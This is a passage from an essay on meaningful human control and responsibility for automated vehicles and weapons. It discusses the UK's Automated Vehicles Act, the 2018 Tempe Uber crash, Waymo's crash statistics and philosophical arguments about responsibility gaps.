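3. Include everyone whose tasks have changed, such as pedestrians who now need training.
4. List the other values that the old design served, set a minimum for each, and check the new design against them.

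A design that meets every minimum in this test has removed the conflict. If it meets the minimums for tracking and tracing only because someone left out difficult journeys, stopped measuring too early or ignored a value that fell too low, it has moved the conflict elsewhere. For the Eastern Scheldt, the answer depends on how much loss of the tidal flats is acceptable. If the loss exceeds that limit, the engineers face a new dilemma and, according to Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and Van de Poel's argument, have a duty to look for a way out of that one too. Otherwise, the erosion is an acceptable drawback of the barrier.

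Shared steering has not yet been tested this way, and the second step would be hard to carry out. The 24 drivers experienced 192 failures in about five and a half hours of automated driving. If a car failed once every 100 hours, still far too often for a car on sale, researchers would need 19,200 hours of driving to observe as many. They could instead give each person one long, quiet drive with a single failure near the end, but would then need 192 participants. Even then, they would learn only how people behave after an hour or two, not after a year of finding nothing wrong.

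## Can someone other than the operator be made answerable?

While engineers look for a better design, there may be a quicker way to raise the tracing level of the cars they can already build. Tracing requires at least one suitable person somewhere in the chain of design and use, who doesn't have to be in the car. So a driver losing track of what the car is doing may not matter, as long as somebody at the manufacturer, in a control room or in a public authority can answer for it.

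Making someone other than the driver answerable could make design D viable. D is the hypothetical car that nobody on board supervises. It scored 97 for tracking but only 20 for tracing, because the manufacturer had left all the responsibility with a driver who had nothing to do. If transferring responsibility raised its tracing score to 80, D would meet minimums of 90 for tracking and 75 for tracing, which none of the five original designs could do.

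### How far the argument reaches

The argument has four steps:

1. A system satisfies the tracing condition if at least one person in the chain understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them to account for its effects.
2. That person need not be the operator.
3. For an automated car, somebody other than the driver meets both requirements.
4. So the car satisfies the tracing condition even if its driver is unaware.

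Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, mention a designer and an employee in a back-up control centre as people who could fill the role. That person doesn't have to follow the car from minute to minute, so an engineer who is asleep when it crashes can still be answerable for the crash. Step 3 is a factual claim that may be true of some manufacturers but not others.

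Even if all four steps hold, the driver may still matter, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also expect designers to make sure that everyone in the chain is capable of their own task. If a car relies on its driver to catch its mistakes, an engineer's excellent understanding won't stop the car when the driver misses one. The argument therefore suits design D, whose driver has no task, much better than design C, whose driver must watch the road. A manufacturer that accepted liability for C would still be relying on attention that most drivers can't keep up.

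### Two halves of a responsible person

Step 3 can fail even when no one has bad intentions. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate what it can do. The programmers rely on the commanders to take responsibility, and the commanders rely on the programmers to understand the weapon.

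Saxon had already proposed better training for commanders, and the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus had proposed making programmers aware of their moral responsibility. We earlier gave the programmers 90 for understanding the weapon and 20 for awareness that they are answerable, and the commanders 30 for understanding and 90 for awareness, which made the tracing level 30. The level would rise to 80 if training raised the commanders' understanding to 80, or if persuasion raised the programmers' awareness to 80. A stricter law that raised the commanders' awareness from 90 to 100 would leave the level at 30.

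Making someone liable mainly affects sub-condition (b), so it helps most when that person already understands the system or has the means to learn how it works.

The same split can occur inside one company. Suppose one engineer knows that a car's cameras fail in low sun, another knows how the car behaves when it stops detecting an object, and the director who signs the safety documents knows neither. Together they know enough to foresee a crash at sunset, but none of them could foresee it alone. The company can pay damages, but tracing requires a person who could have foreseen the crash.

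### What Britain's law transfers

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is an unusually detailed attempt to move responsibility away from the driver. It applies only to vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, in specified places and conditions, without anyone watching the road and ready to step in at once. A level 2 car doesn't qualify, so a manufacturer can't use the Act to avoid the problems of design C. The Act divides responsibility among several roles.

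| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | A body, such as the manufacturer, that a public register lists for each authorised vehicle | Keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself |
| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take control but isn't driving | Taking over when the car asks, and matters such as tolls |
| Licensed operator | A body that oversees journeys without a user-in-charge | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them |
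| Nominated individual | A person whom one of these bodies names, with that person's consent | The information that the body gives to the government |

While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how it drives. If it runs a red light, the government can order the authorised entity to correct the problem, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge still breaks the law. The immunity ends once the car has prompted the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. Even then, the user remains immune if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond.

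The nominated individual is the most interesting part for tracing. If a company gives the government false safety information, or withholds information it had to provide, the nominated individual commits the same offence unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the offence are also guilty.

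Someone who could go to prison over a safety report has a strong reason to find out whether it is true, so here the threat of punishment also encourages understanding. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct human control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. The focus on information also makes sense because moving responsibility from a driver to a company replaces direct control with indirect control, and the company holds most of the evidence on which that trust depends.

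However, the nominated individual answers for the information, not for the driving. Someone who honestly reports that a car drives badly in low sun has met their duty under this part of the Act, although the government could then restrict the car or withdraw its authorisation. Parliament also allowed ministers to require a nominated individual but did not oblige them to. The Act therefore guarantees that a company will be answerable, but whether a suitable person will be too depends on regulations and on whom companies choose.

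### What has happened since

The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Ministers published a draft in June 2026. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, puts full implementation in the second half of 2027.

The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the draft doesn't address how the car hands control back to the user-in-charge, which other rules will cover. This gap is important for now because responsibility returns to the person at the handover. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers took from 2 to 26 seconds to take over. The Act requires the car to allow enough time but doesn't specify how long. If the rules allowed ten seconds, the minimum in UN Regulation 157, a slow driver could become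 responsible for a car she was not yet ready to drive.

Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for a separate permit to run automated passenger services (Department for Transport, 2026). But the service that Uber and the British company Wayve launched in September did not use this route, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). The cars have ordinary private hire licences, so every trip needs a trained and licensed driver on board (newmobility.news, *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides*, 2026).

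Infostart's *Ellepték az önvezető taxik Londont* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes why a safety driver is still useful. One of the cars mistook a parked vehicle for the end of a queue and waited behind it until the safety driver steered around it. Britain has legislated to transfer responsibility from the driver to the company, but in October 2026 the safety driver was still answerable for a London robotaxi.

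### When a carmaker offers to pay

Some carmakers have offered to accept liability without waiting for legislation. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz later took a similar position on Drive Pilot, a level 3 system it began selling in Germany in 2022.

Such a promise helps victims, who no longer have to prove that a driver was careless, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the car. An insurer can promise to pay for a house fire without knowing how the house is wired, because it only needs to know how many similar houses burn down each year. A carmaker can likewise use crash statistics to work out the cost of its promise, even if nobody in the company knows when the car is likely to fail.

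Liability gives the company a reason to find out, but only up to the amount it expects to pay for a crash. Suppose a software fault will kill five people, the company expects to pay €4 million for each death, and correcting the fault would cost €30 million. The deaths would cost it €20 million, so a company that cared only about money would leave the fault in place. An engineer who knew about the fault and expected to face the five families would probably not see leaving it there as a €10 million saving.

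Calvert and colleagues describe a classification by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that makes the same point in another way. It distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap:

- Nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm.
- People can't make sense of what they did with the system or explain it to each other.
- Citizens can't get an explanation of a public agency's decision.
- The people who design, use or interact with the system are not aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations.

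A promise to pay doesn't close any of these gaps by itself. The last gap matters most for preventing harm, and it closes only if the promise changes what people inside the company know and do.

### Supervising from a distance

Remote supervision keeps a human on duty but outside the car, and experience with other kinds of transport suggests some risks. Calvert and colleagues cite studies from 2013 and 2014 in which unmanned aircraft had accidents about 100 times as often as piloted general aircraft, largely because of poorly designed controls and displays. The comparison is old and drones differ from cars, but poorly designed controls and displays are also a known problem in automated driving. Calvert and colleagues also report that operators described working with dynamic positioning, which holds a ship in place automatically, as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

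A control room for robotaxis could easily be similar. Suppose one person supervises 20 cars, each car needs help once every 50 hours, and each request takes three minutes. She receives a request every two and a half hours and is busy for about 2 per cent of her shift. If a power cut then puts the traffic lights out and all 20 cars need help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes.

Some remote staff, such as Waymo's, don't drive the car. When its software requests help with a confusing situation, they can advise it, for example on which lane is open, while the software continues to do the driving. This reduces the danger of a late or clumsy remote intervention. But someone who advises a stationary car about a blocked lane can't prevent a crash that unfolds in two seconds at 50 km/h, so she is not the right person to answer for it.

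The British Act partly recognises this by making the licensed operator responsible for dealing with problems during a journey and the authorised entity responsible for how the car drives. This division is sensible, but it could recreate the case of the programmers and the commanders. The supervisor may expect to take the blame for whatever happens on her shift without knowing how the software uses her answers. The engineers may know how it uses them but assume that she will notice when something goes wrong.

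### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

One person sat at the wheel to supervise the car. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the drive looking away from the road, and that her phone had distracted her. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

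The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 70 km/h, the car was then roughly 110 metres away, around four times the distance it needed to stop by braking hard. But the system kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and lost track of her path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. When it finally identified the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited another second because engineers had built in a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

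Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what operators were doing. The NTSB called the operator's distraction the probable cause. It listed the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and criticised Arizona's supervision of the tests.

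Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged only the operator, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because flying was usually automated. Elish argues that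 public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the system that had prepared them so badly.

Tempe fits this description only partly. The operator had real control, since she could have braked, and her looking at a phone was closer to watching a film at the wheel than to drifting off despite trying to concentrate. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But her fault doesn't account for the missing pedestrian rule, the one-second delay or the decision to leave her alone in the car, which were other people's choices.

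Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an example from moral philosophy in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to select one prisoner to be shot, and says he will shoot them all if Jim refuses. Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, because he set up the choice. Uber wasn't threatening anybody, and its operator had a good option, which was to watch the road. But the company set up the conditions under which she was likely to stop watching, and it was much better placed than she was to know how often that happens.

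### What a transfer needs in order to count

These cases suggest four requirements for moving the tracing role from an operator to someone else:

1. A particular human being takes the role before anything goes wrong, and knows it.
2. That person understands where the system is likely to fail, or can oblige other people to tell them.
3. They have the authority to restrict, change or stop the system.
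4. The operator no longer has to catch the failures for which the new person answers.

A carmaker's promise to pay doesn't ensure any of the four conditions. A remote supervisor usually meets the first, but may lack the knowledge or authority that the second and third require. The British Act could satisfy all four if ministers require a nominated individual, companies choose somebody with the power to withdraw a car, and the handover rules don't return the hardest moments to the driver. At Tempe, Uber still relied on the operator to catch the system's failures, so no transfer had taken place.

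The third requirement is easy to neglect. Suppose a company appoints a safety director who understands the car thoroughly and accepts responsibility for it, but only the sales director can delay a launch. The safety director meets (a) and (b), so the company would score high on a strict reading of the tracing condition. But she can't prevent the harm she foresees, and if it happens, she may become a crumple zone like the operator in Tempe.

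### Whose reasons the car then follows

Successfully transferring responsibility can still affect tracking, because whoever answers for a car will want it to avoid the harms they are answerable for, and these are not always the harms that matter most to the public. A company that pays for crashes but not for delays has a reason to make its cars stop whenever a situation is unclear, even if they block a bus or an ambulance. One respondent to the British government's call for evidence warned that people might drive more aggressively around cars they found too cautious.

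The Act requires principles that would make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government's draft sets only that minimum. Industry respondents had argued that a higher standard would be impossible to measure and would depart from emerging international rules. Other respondents thought the proposed standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The government still expects it to improve road safety, because some drivers are drunk or distracted. It cites a study by Waymo, which reported that its cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles in the United States. Waymo was studying its own cars, though other researchers reviewed the study before publication.

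If cars can do that much better than people, a standard based on people leaves the company a lot of freedom. Suppose it can set a robotaxi to have 60 per cent fewer crashes than a careful driver, or to drive faster, complete more trips and have only 10 per cent fewer. Both settings meet the standard. The company earns money from every trip, so it may choose the faster setting if the extra fares are worth more than the extra compensation, even though cyclists would prefer the safer one.

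The Act covers some harms besides crashes. If an authorised car breaks a traffic rule, or a company breaches its own requirements, the government can make the company put right even "inconvenience or annoyance" to other road users. But some public concerns don't involve any breach, so a company could run its cars flawlessly and have no reason to respond to them. For example, Infostart reports that Adam Tranter, a former walking and cycling commissioner for the West Midlands, argues that London doesn't need more cars. He points out that a car carries only 1.2 people on average and that robotaxis spend much of their time without passengers. He also fears that their spread will lead to restrictions on where people can walk.

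It seems safer for the company to answer for how its cars behave, while a public body decides which reasons the cars must respond to and investigates when they don't. Although a public authority is supposed to act for everyone, making it answerable for the cars it approved would give it a reason to play down their faults.

British law leaves some of that second job to local government. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Day, explains that a company needs both a national permit and the local licensing authority's consent to run a driverless taxi service. In October 2026, the London Assembly's transport committee asked which problems London wants the technology to solve. techUK, which represents technology companies, replied that the public chooses automated vehicles for their benefits, and that local consent works best when aligned with the national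 framework. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a pedestrian who has to wait longer to cross the road has no such choice. If local consent only repeats the national decision, she loses one of the few ways she has to make the cars respond to her reasons.

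## If every available design falls short on one condition, which should give way?

Sometimes none of these remedies is available in time. Suppose the floors are 90 for tracking and 75 for tracing, nobody has built design F, and no manufacturer can name a suitable person to answer for its cars. A and B then miss the tracking floor, scoring 80 and 88, while C and D miss the tracing floor, scoring 55 and 20. A regulator who must decide this year can approve a car that responds too poorly, approve a car that nobody understands well enough to answer for, or approve nothing.

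None of these cars is under meaningful human control, so she has to decide which shortfall is less bad. The 2018 definition doesn't rank the shortfalls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that lacks tracing to a brainwashed person, and a system that lacks tracking to someone acting under the influence of drugs or a phobia. Neither person is in control, and it is hard to say which of them has less control.

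### The case for tracing

Someone who would never give up tracing can argue like this:

1. People prevent a harm only if they can foresee it and think that preventing it is up to them.
2. When a system falls below the tracing floor, nobody in the chain is in that position.
3. A good safety record covers only the conditions in which the system has already run.
4. So when conditions change, nobody is likely to see the danger and stop the system in time.

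In May 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, stopped using freeways in Phoenix and elsewhere to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data listed no incident of this kind in Phoenix, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. People at the company seem to have known enough about the cars' limits to act on a weakness before it hurt anyone, at least there.

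This kind of knowledge matters more for software than for human drivers. A drunk driver endangers a few streets for one night, but a faulty update can put the same mistake into every car in a fleet by the next morning, and last year's crash rate would not reveal the problem.

But people can also stop a system they don't understand. Regulators sometimes withdraw a medicine without knowing how it harms patients, because those who take it die more often. They could treat a car the same way by watching its crash rate, but this works only after the car has hurt enough people for a pattern to emerge.

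If D really is safer than A, insisting on tracing also means that some people will die each year who would have lived if D had been on the road. How much these deaths should count depends partly on how many there are.

### The case for tracking

Davidovic argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, it is very hard to justify keeping one there for safety. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a similar point about cars in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He says people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the number of people human drivers kill.

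Both arguments depend on the empirical claim that the system does much less harm than people do. For cars, most of the evidence comes from Waymo. The newest comparison that has clearly passed peer review is the one the British government cited, which Kusano and other Waymo researchers published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 11 types of crash and counts them regardless of who was at fault, as Waymo explains.

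*Rise of the machines* (2026) is a more independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Waymo voluntarily provided its mileage, and the IIHS researchers counted the crashes themselves. The study covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report even trivial bumps, which human drivers rarely report. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo also publishes a running comparison on its website.

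| | Kusano and colleagues | *Rise of the machines* | Waymo's running figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 56.7 million | About 50 million | 271.3 million, to June 2026 |
| All crashes that people would report to the police | | 68% fewer | |
| Crashes with any injury | | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury | 85% fewer | | 95% fewer, including deaths |
| Crashes that injure pedestrians | 92% fewer | | 93% fewer |

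These differences are large and do not depend on Waymo's own counting, but all three comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Driverless taxis also often travel empty. Having fewer people on board to injure could make the injury figures look better than they should, but it cannot explain the figures for pedestrians. The IIHS results rest on only 64 driverless crashes and vary between cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports a crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent below in San Francisco, and 4 per cent above in Austin, where the sample was small.

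It also matters which human drivers D is compared with. An average driver is sometimes drunk or half asleep, and may have an old car, so the regulator needs to compare D with new cars like A and B, which already help their drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which insurance claims for injuries over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92 per cent lower than for drivers in general, and still 90 per cent lower than for drivers of the latest cars with driver assistance.

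We know much less about deaths alone. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with the 58 it would have expected from human drivers. Three crashes are too few to estimate how often such cars kill people. If the overall rates held, there would be about 20 more serious crashes for every 100 million miles that people drove themselves instead of riding in a Waymo.

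However, this does not show that we can do without tracing. Waymo's cars have no driver, like design D, but the company still employs people who study the cars' mistakes and can take them off a road. The crash figures are strong evidence against insisting on an answerable *operator*. To test whether tracing itself leads to more deaths, we would need an equally safe car that nobody understood or answered for, and we would have less reason to expect that car to stay safe.

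### Can we live with a responsibility gap?

Both arguments so far treat a responsibility gap as a loss, even if it is sometimes worth accepting. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some gaps are good. He starts with tragic choices, in which obligations conflict and a person must sacrifice one, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

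Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comforting but false. They can make the choice and take responsibility for it, but they may feel guilty, and others may blame them for a decision that had no right answer. Or they can delegate the choice, as two farmers might ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. This often moves the distress to somebody else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, so delegating to it may do the least harm, but only if we do not look for a person to blame afterward.

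The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that people can shed responsibility by delegating. If hospital managers let software decide how to share out a budget, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had decided themselves. Danaher accepts that they are responsible for choosing the software, but he thinks this choice can be blameless even when the result is painful, just as the farmers can be right to go to an arbitrator whatever the arbitrator decides. He also accepts that companies could falsely call a choice tragic to avoid blame, so he wants a public discussion before anyone delegates.

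Danaher's argument applies to few of the failures of self-driving cars. A car that must hit one of two people may face a tragic choice, but the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe could have braked without sacrificing anyone. Danaher also says that we should delegate only when we are confident that the machine is reliable and takes account of the moral trade-offs. Somebody must therefore understand the machine well, as sub-condition (a) requires. He would relax mainly (b), and only for tragic choices.

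In 2022, Peter Königs argued more broadly that responsibility gaps may arise, but that "we need not be too concerned about them". The main worry is that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody can be blamed. Königs replies that a gap arises only when nobody was careless or malicious. An engineer who skips a test is still to blame for what follows, so she has a reason to do the test.

One of the two objections in Champagne's (2025) *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* is about meaning. A hurricane can pass harmlessly at sea, but a calamity is troubling by definition, and Champagne thinks a responsibility gap is too. This shows at most that a gap is regrettable, and many regrettable things are worth accepting, such as the side effects of a life-saving medicine.

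His other objection is that once a machine makes its own decisions, its maker can't foresee or limit them, so it makes no sense to look for the maker's carelessness. He means autonomy in a strict sense, similar to free will. Cars on sale are not like that, since engineers can test them, measure their crash rates and restrict where they go. Königs seems right that carelessness still counts for such cars.

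But if Königs is right, design D is harder to defend. Selling a car that nobody understands is itself careless, at least if the manufacturer could have found out more. His argument excuses only the few harms that remain after people have taken proper care, so it doesn't excuse a manufacturer that misses the tracing floor because it never tried to reach it.

### Narrowing the domain, or refusing

The regulator may avoid ranking the conditions by approving a car for fewer situations. B scores 88 for tracking, 2 points below the floor. Suppose that darkness and heavy rain account for 10 per cent of the situations it meets, weighted by seriousness, and that it responds correctly in only 60 per cent of them. It must then respond correctly in about 91 per cent of the rest, so it would pass the tracking floor if it steered only in daylight and reasonable weather. Its tracing score should stay at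 80 or rise, because the driver would have fewer limits to learn, so B should pass both floors.

This does not remove the conflict for night driving, when the owner has to drive much as she does now. But it leaves nobody worse off, as long as the car enforces the limit itself and gives her time to take over when the rain starts. If the limit appears only in the manual, some drivers will let the car drive itself in the rain anyway.

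Narrowing the domain helps much less with D. A smaller area makes the car easier to understand, but D's main problem is that nobody who understands the car accepts that they are answerable for it. An engineer who does not feel responsible for a car in a whole city may still not feel responsible for it in one district.

The remaining option is to refuse every design. Davidovic, despite her doubts about human control, thinks there may be AI systems we should simply not use, such as killer robots that rely on facial recognition. Champagne likewise mentions not releasing autonomous robots at all. The effect of refusing depends on what people do instead. If the regulator refuses everything but ordinary new cars, people will buy those, and they are close to Design A, which misses the tracking floor by 10 points. Refusing every new design on the road therefore means accepting poor tracking. Refusing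 a weapon need not have a similar effect, because people can often choose not to attack.

### Why weapons and cars may need different answers

A regulator can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because people drive billions of miles under similar conditions. There is no such benchmark for an autonomous weapon that targets people in a town. Each war is different, and enemies change their behaviour to deceive the weapon. Claims that it would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would are therefore much harder to check, and if they are wrong, many civilians may die before anyone finds out.

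The people at risk also differ in how much say they have and what they stand to gain. A cyclist did not choose to share the road with driverless taxis, but she can vote for the politicians who decide, and if Waymo's figure of 86 per cent fewer cyclist injuries is right, she has a good reason to agree to the taxis. Civilians in a town under attack have no say in the decision and may gain nothing from it.

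Intention matters too, because a carmaker tries to avoid the deaths it foresees its cars causing, whereas a weapon that selects a person to kill is meant to cause that death. Some critics, including the Holy See, hold that letting a machine control life and death is wrong in itself, however advanced the machine is. A narrower reason to insist on tracing for weapons is that someone who sets out to kill a particular person should be able to say why that person was a legitimate target. The system's usual accuracy explains why the commander trusted it, but not why it should have killed this person.

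These differences don't separate all weapons from all cars. A ship's defence system such as Aegis is mainly aimed at missiles, and there may be no time to approve each shot. There is a strong case for putting tracking first there, and a commander who chose the settings in advance may meet the tracing condition anyway. Outsiders can still be at risk. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

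It can be reasonable to accept somewhat weak tracing in a car for a limited time if independent evidence shows that the car is much safer. Weapons that select people should still meet the minimum standard for tracing. If such a weapon can't also meet the minimum standard for tracking, even in a narrow setting, armed forces should not use it.

### Judgement instead of a formula

That conclusion came from judgement, not a formula. Van de Poel, whose work on conflicting values also covers floors and scoring, treats judgement as another way to deal with such conflicts. The designer asks which values are at stake in this case, what each requires here, and whether they have common ground.

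Tracking and tracing both serve to prevent harm, so the regulator can ask how much of tracing's contribution to safety she could replace by other means, such as close monitoring of crashes. She can also compare the shortfalls. B misses the tracking floor by 2 points, less than the 3-point measurement error assumed earlier, while D misses the tracing floor by 55. That favours a restricted approval for B, but she should also find out how many injuries a 9-point difference in tracking represents, since it could be few or very many.

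Judgement can hide prejudice or pressure from a manufacturer. Danaher describes a related dispute about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Some defenders of the software like it because using it requires people to state their trade-offs, whereas a judge can make the same trade-offs without anybody noticing. He replies that it is sometimes better to leave tragic trade-offs vague. Vagueness may spare a doctor some pain, but it is a poor rule for a regulator, whose decision affects thousands of strangers. She should write down her reasons and check that she would accept them from a manufacturer she disliked.

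### What people are still owed

Even a good decision leaves a moral residue, as it did for the mother who missed one of the two school plays. Danaher supports this with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If you think you married on a Friday and then learn that it was a Saturday, nothing is left of the old belief, but if you choose to spend the summer in Aruba instead of New York, you may still wish you had seen New York.

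If the regulator approves a car with weak tracing and it kills someone, the victim's family should not have to prove that anyone was at fault before receiving money. Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which compensate people without making an individual liable. Waymo reports about one serious crash per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fund that paid €4 million per crash would cost about 4 euro cents a mile. Companies with higher crash rates should pay more per mile into the fund, or they will have less reason to improve.

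Money does not replace an explanation, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* counts the lack of one as a separate gap. Even if nobody can explain why the car failed to detect a pedestrian, investigators can establish what happened, and the regulator can explain her decision to allow the car on the road although she knew that its tracing was weak.

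If she keeps the safer car off the road instead, some of the people human drivers kill would otherwise have lived. Nobody can tell which ones, so no family will ever ask her for an explanation, and the victims are easy to neglect. She can at least publish an estimate of how many more serious crashes her decision will lead to, and spend money on preventing crashes in other ways, such as lower speed limits and safer crossings.

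Either way, she also has a duty to keep looking for a better design, and she can build that duty into her decision. If she approves the design, she can make the approval expire after two years, which forces the manufacturer to return with better evidence. If she refuses it, she should state what the manufacturer would have to show to reverse the refusal. Both approaches require data that regulators often lack. ConsumerAffairs reports that American companies must report crashes involving automated cars but generally not how many miles the cars drive. Only Waymo gave IIHS its mileage, so the researchers could not work out a meaningful crash rate for any other company.
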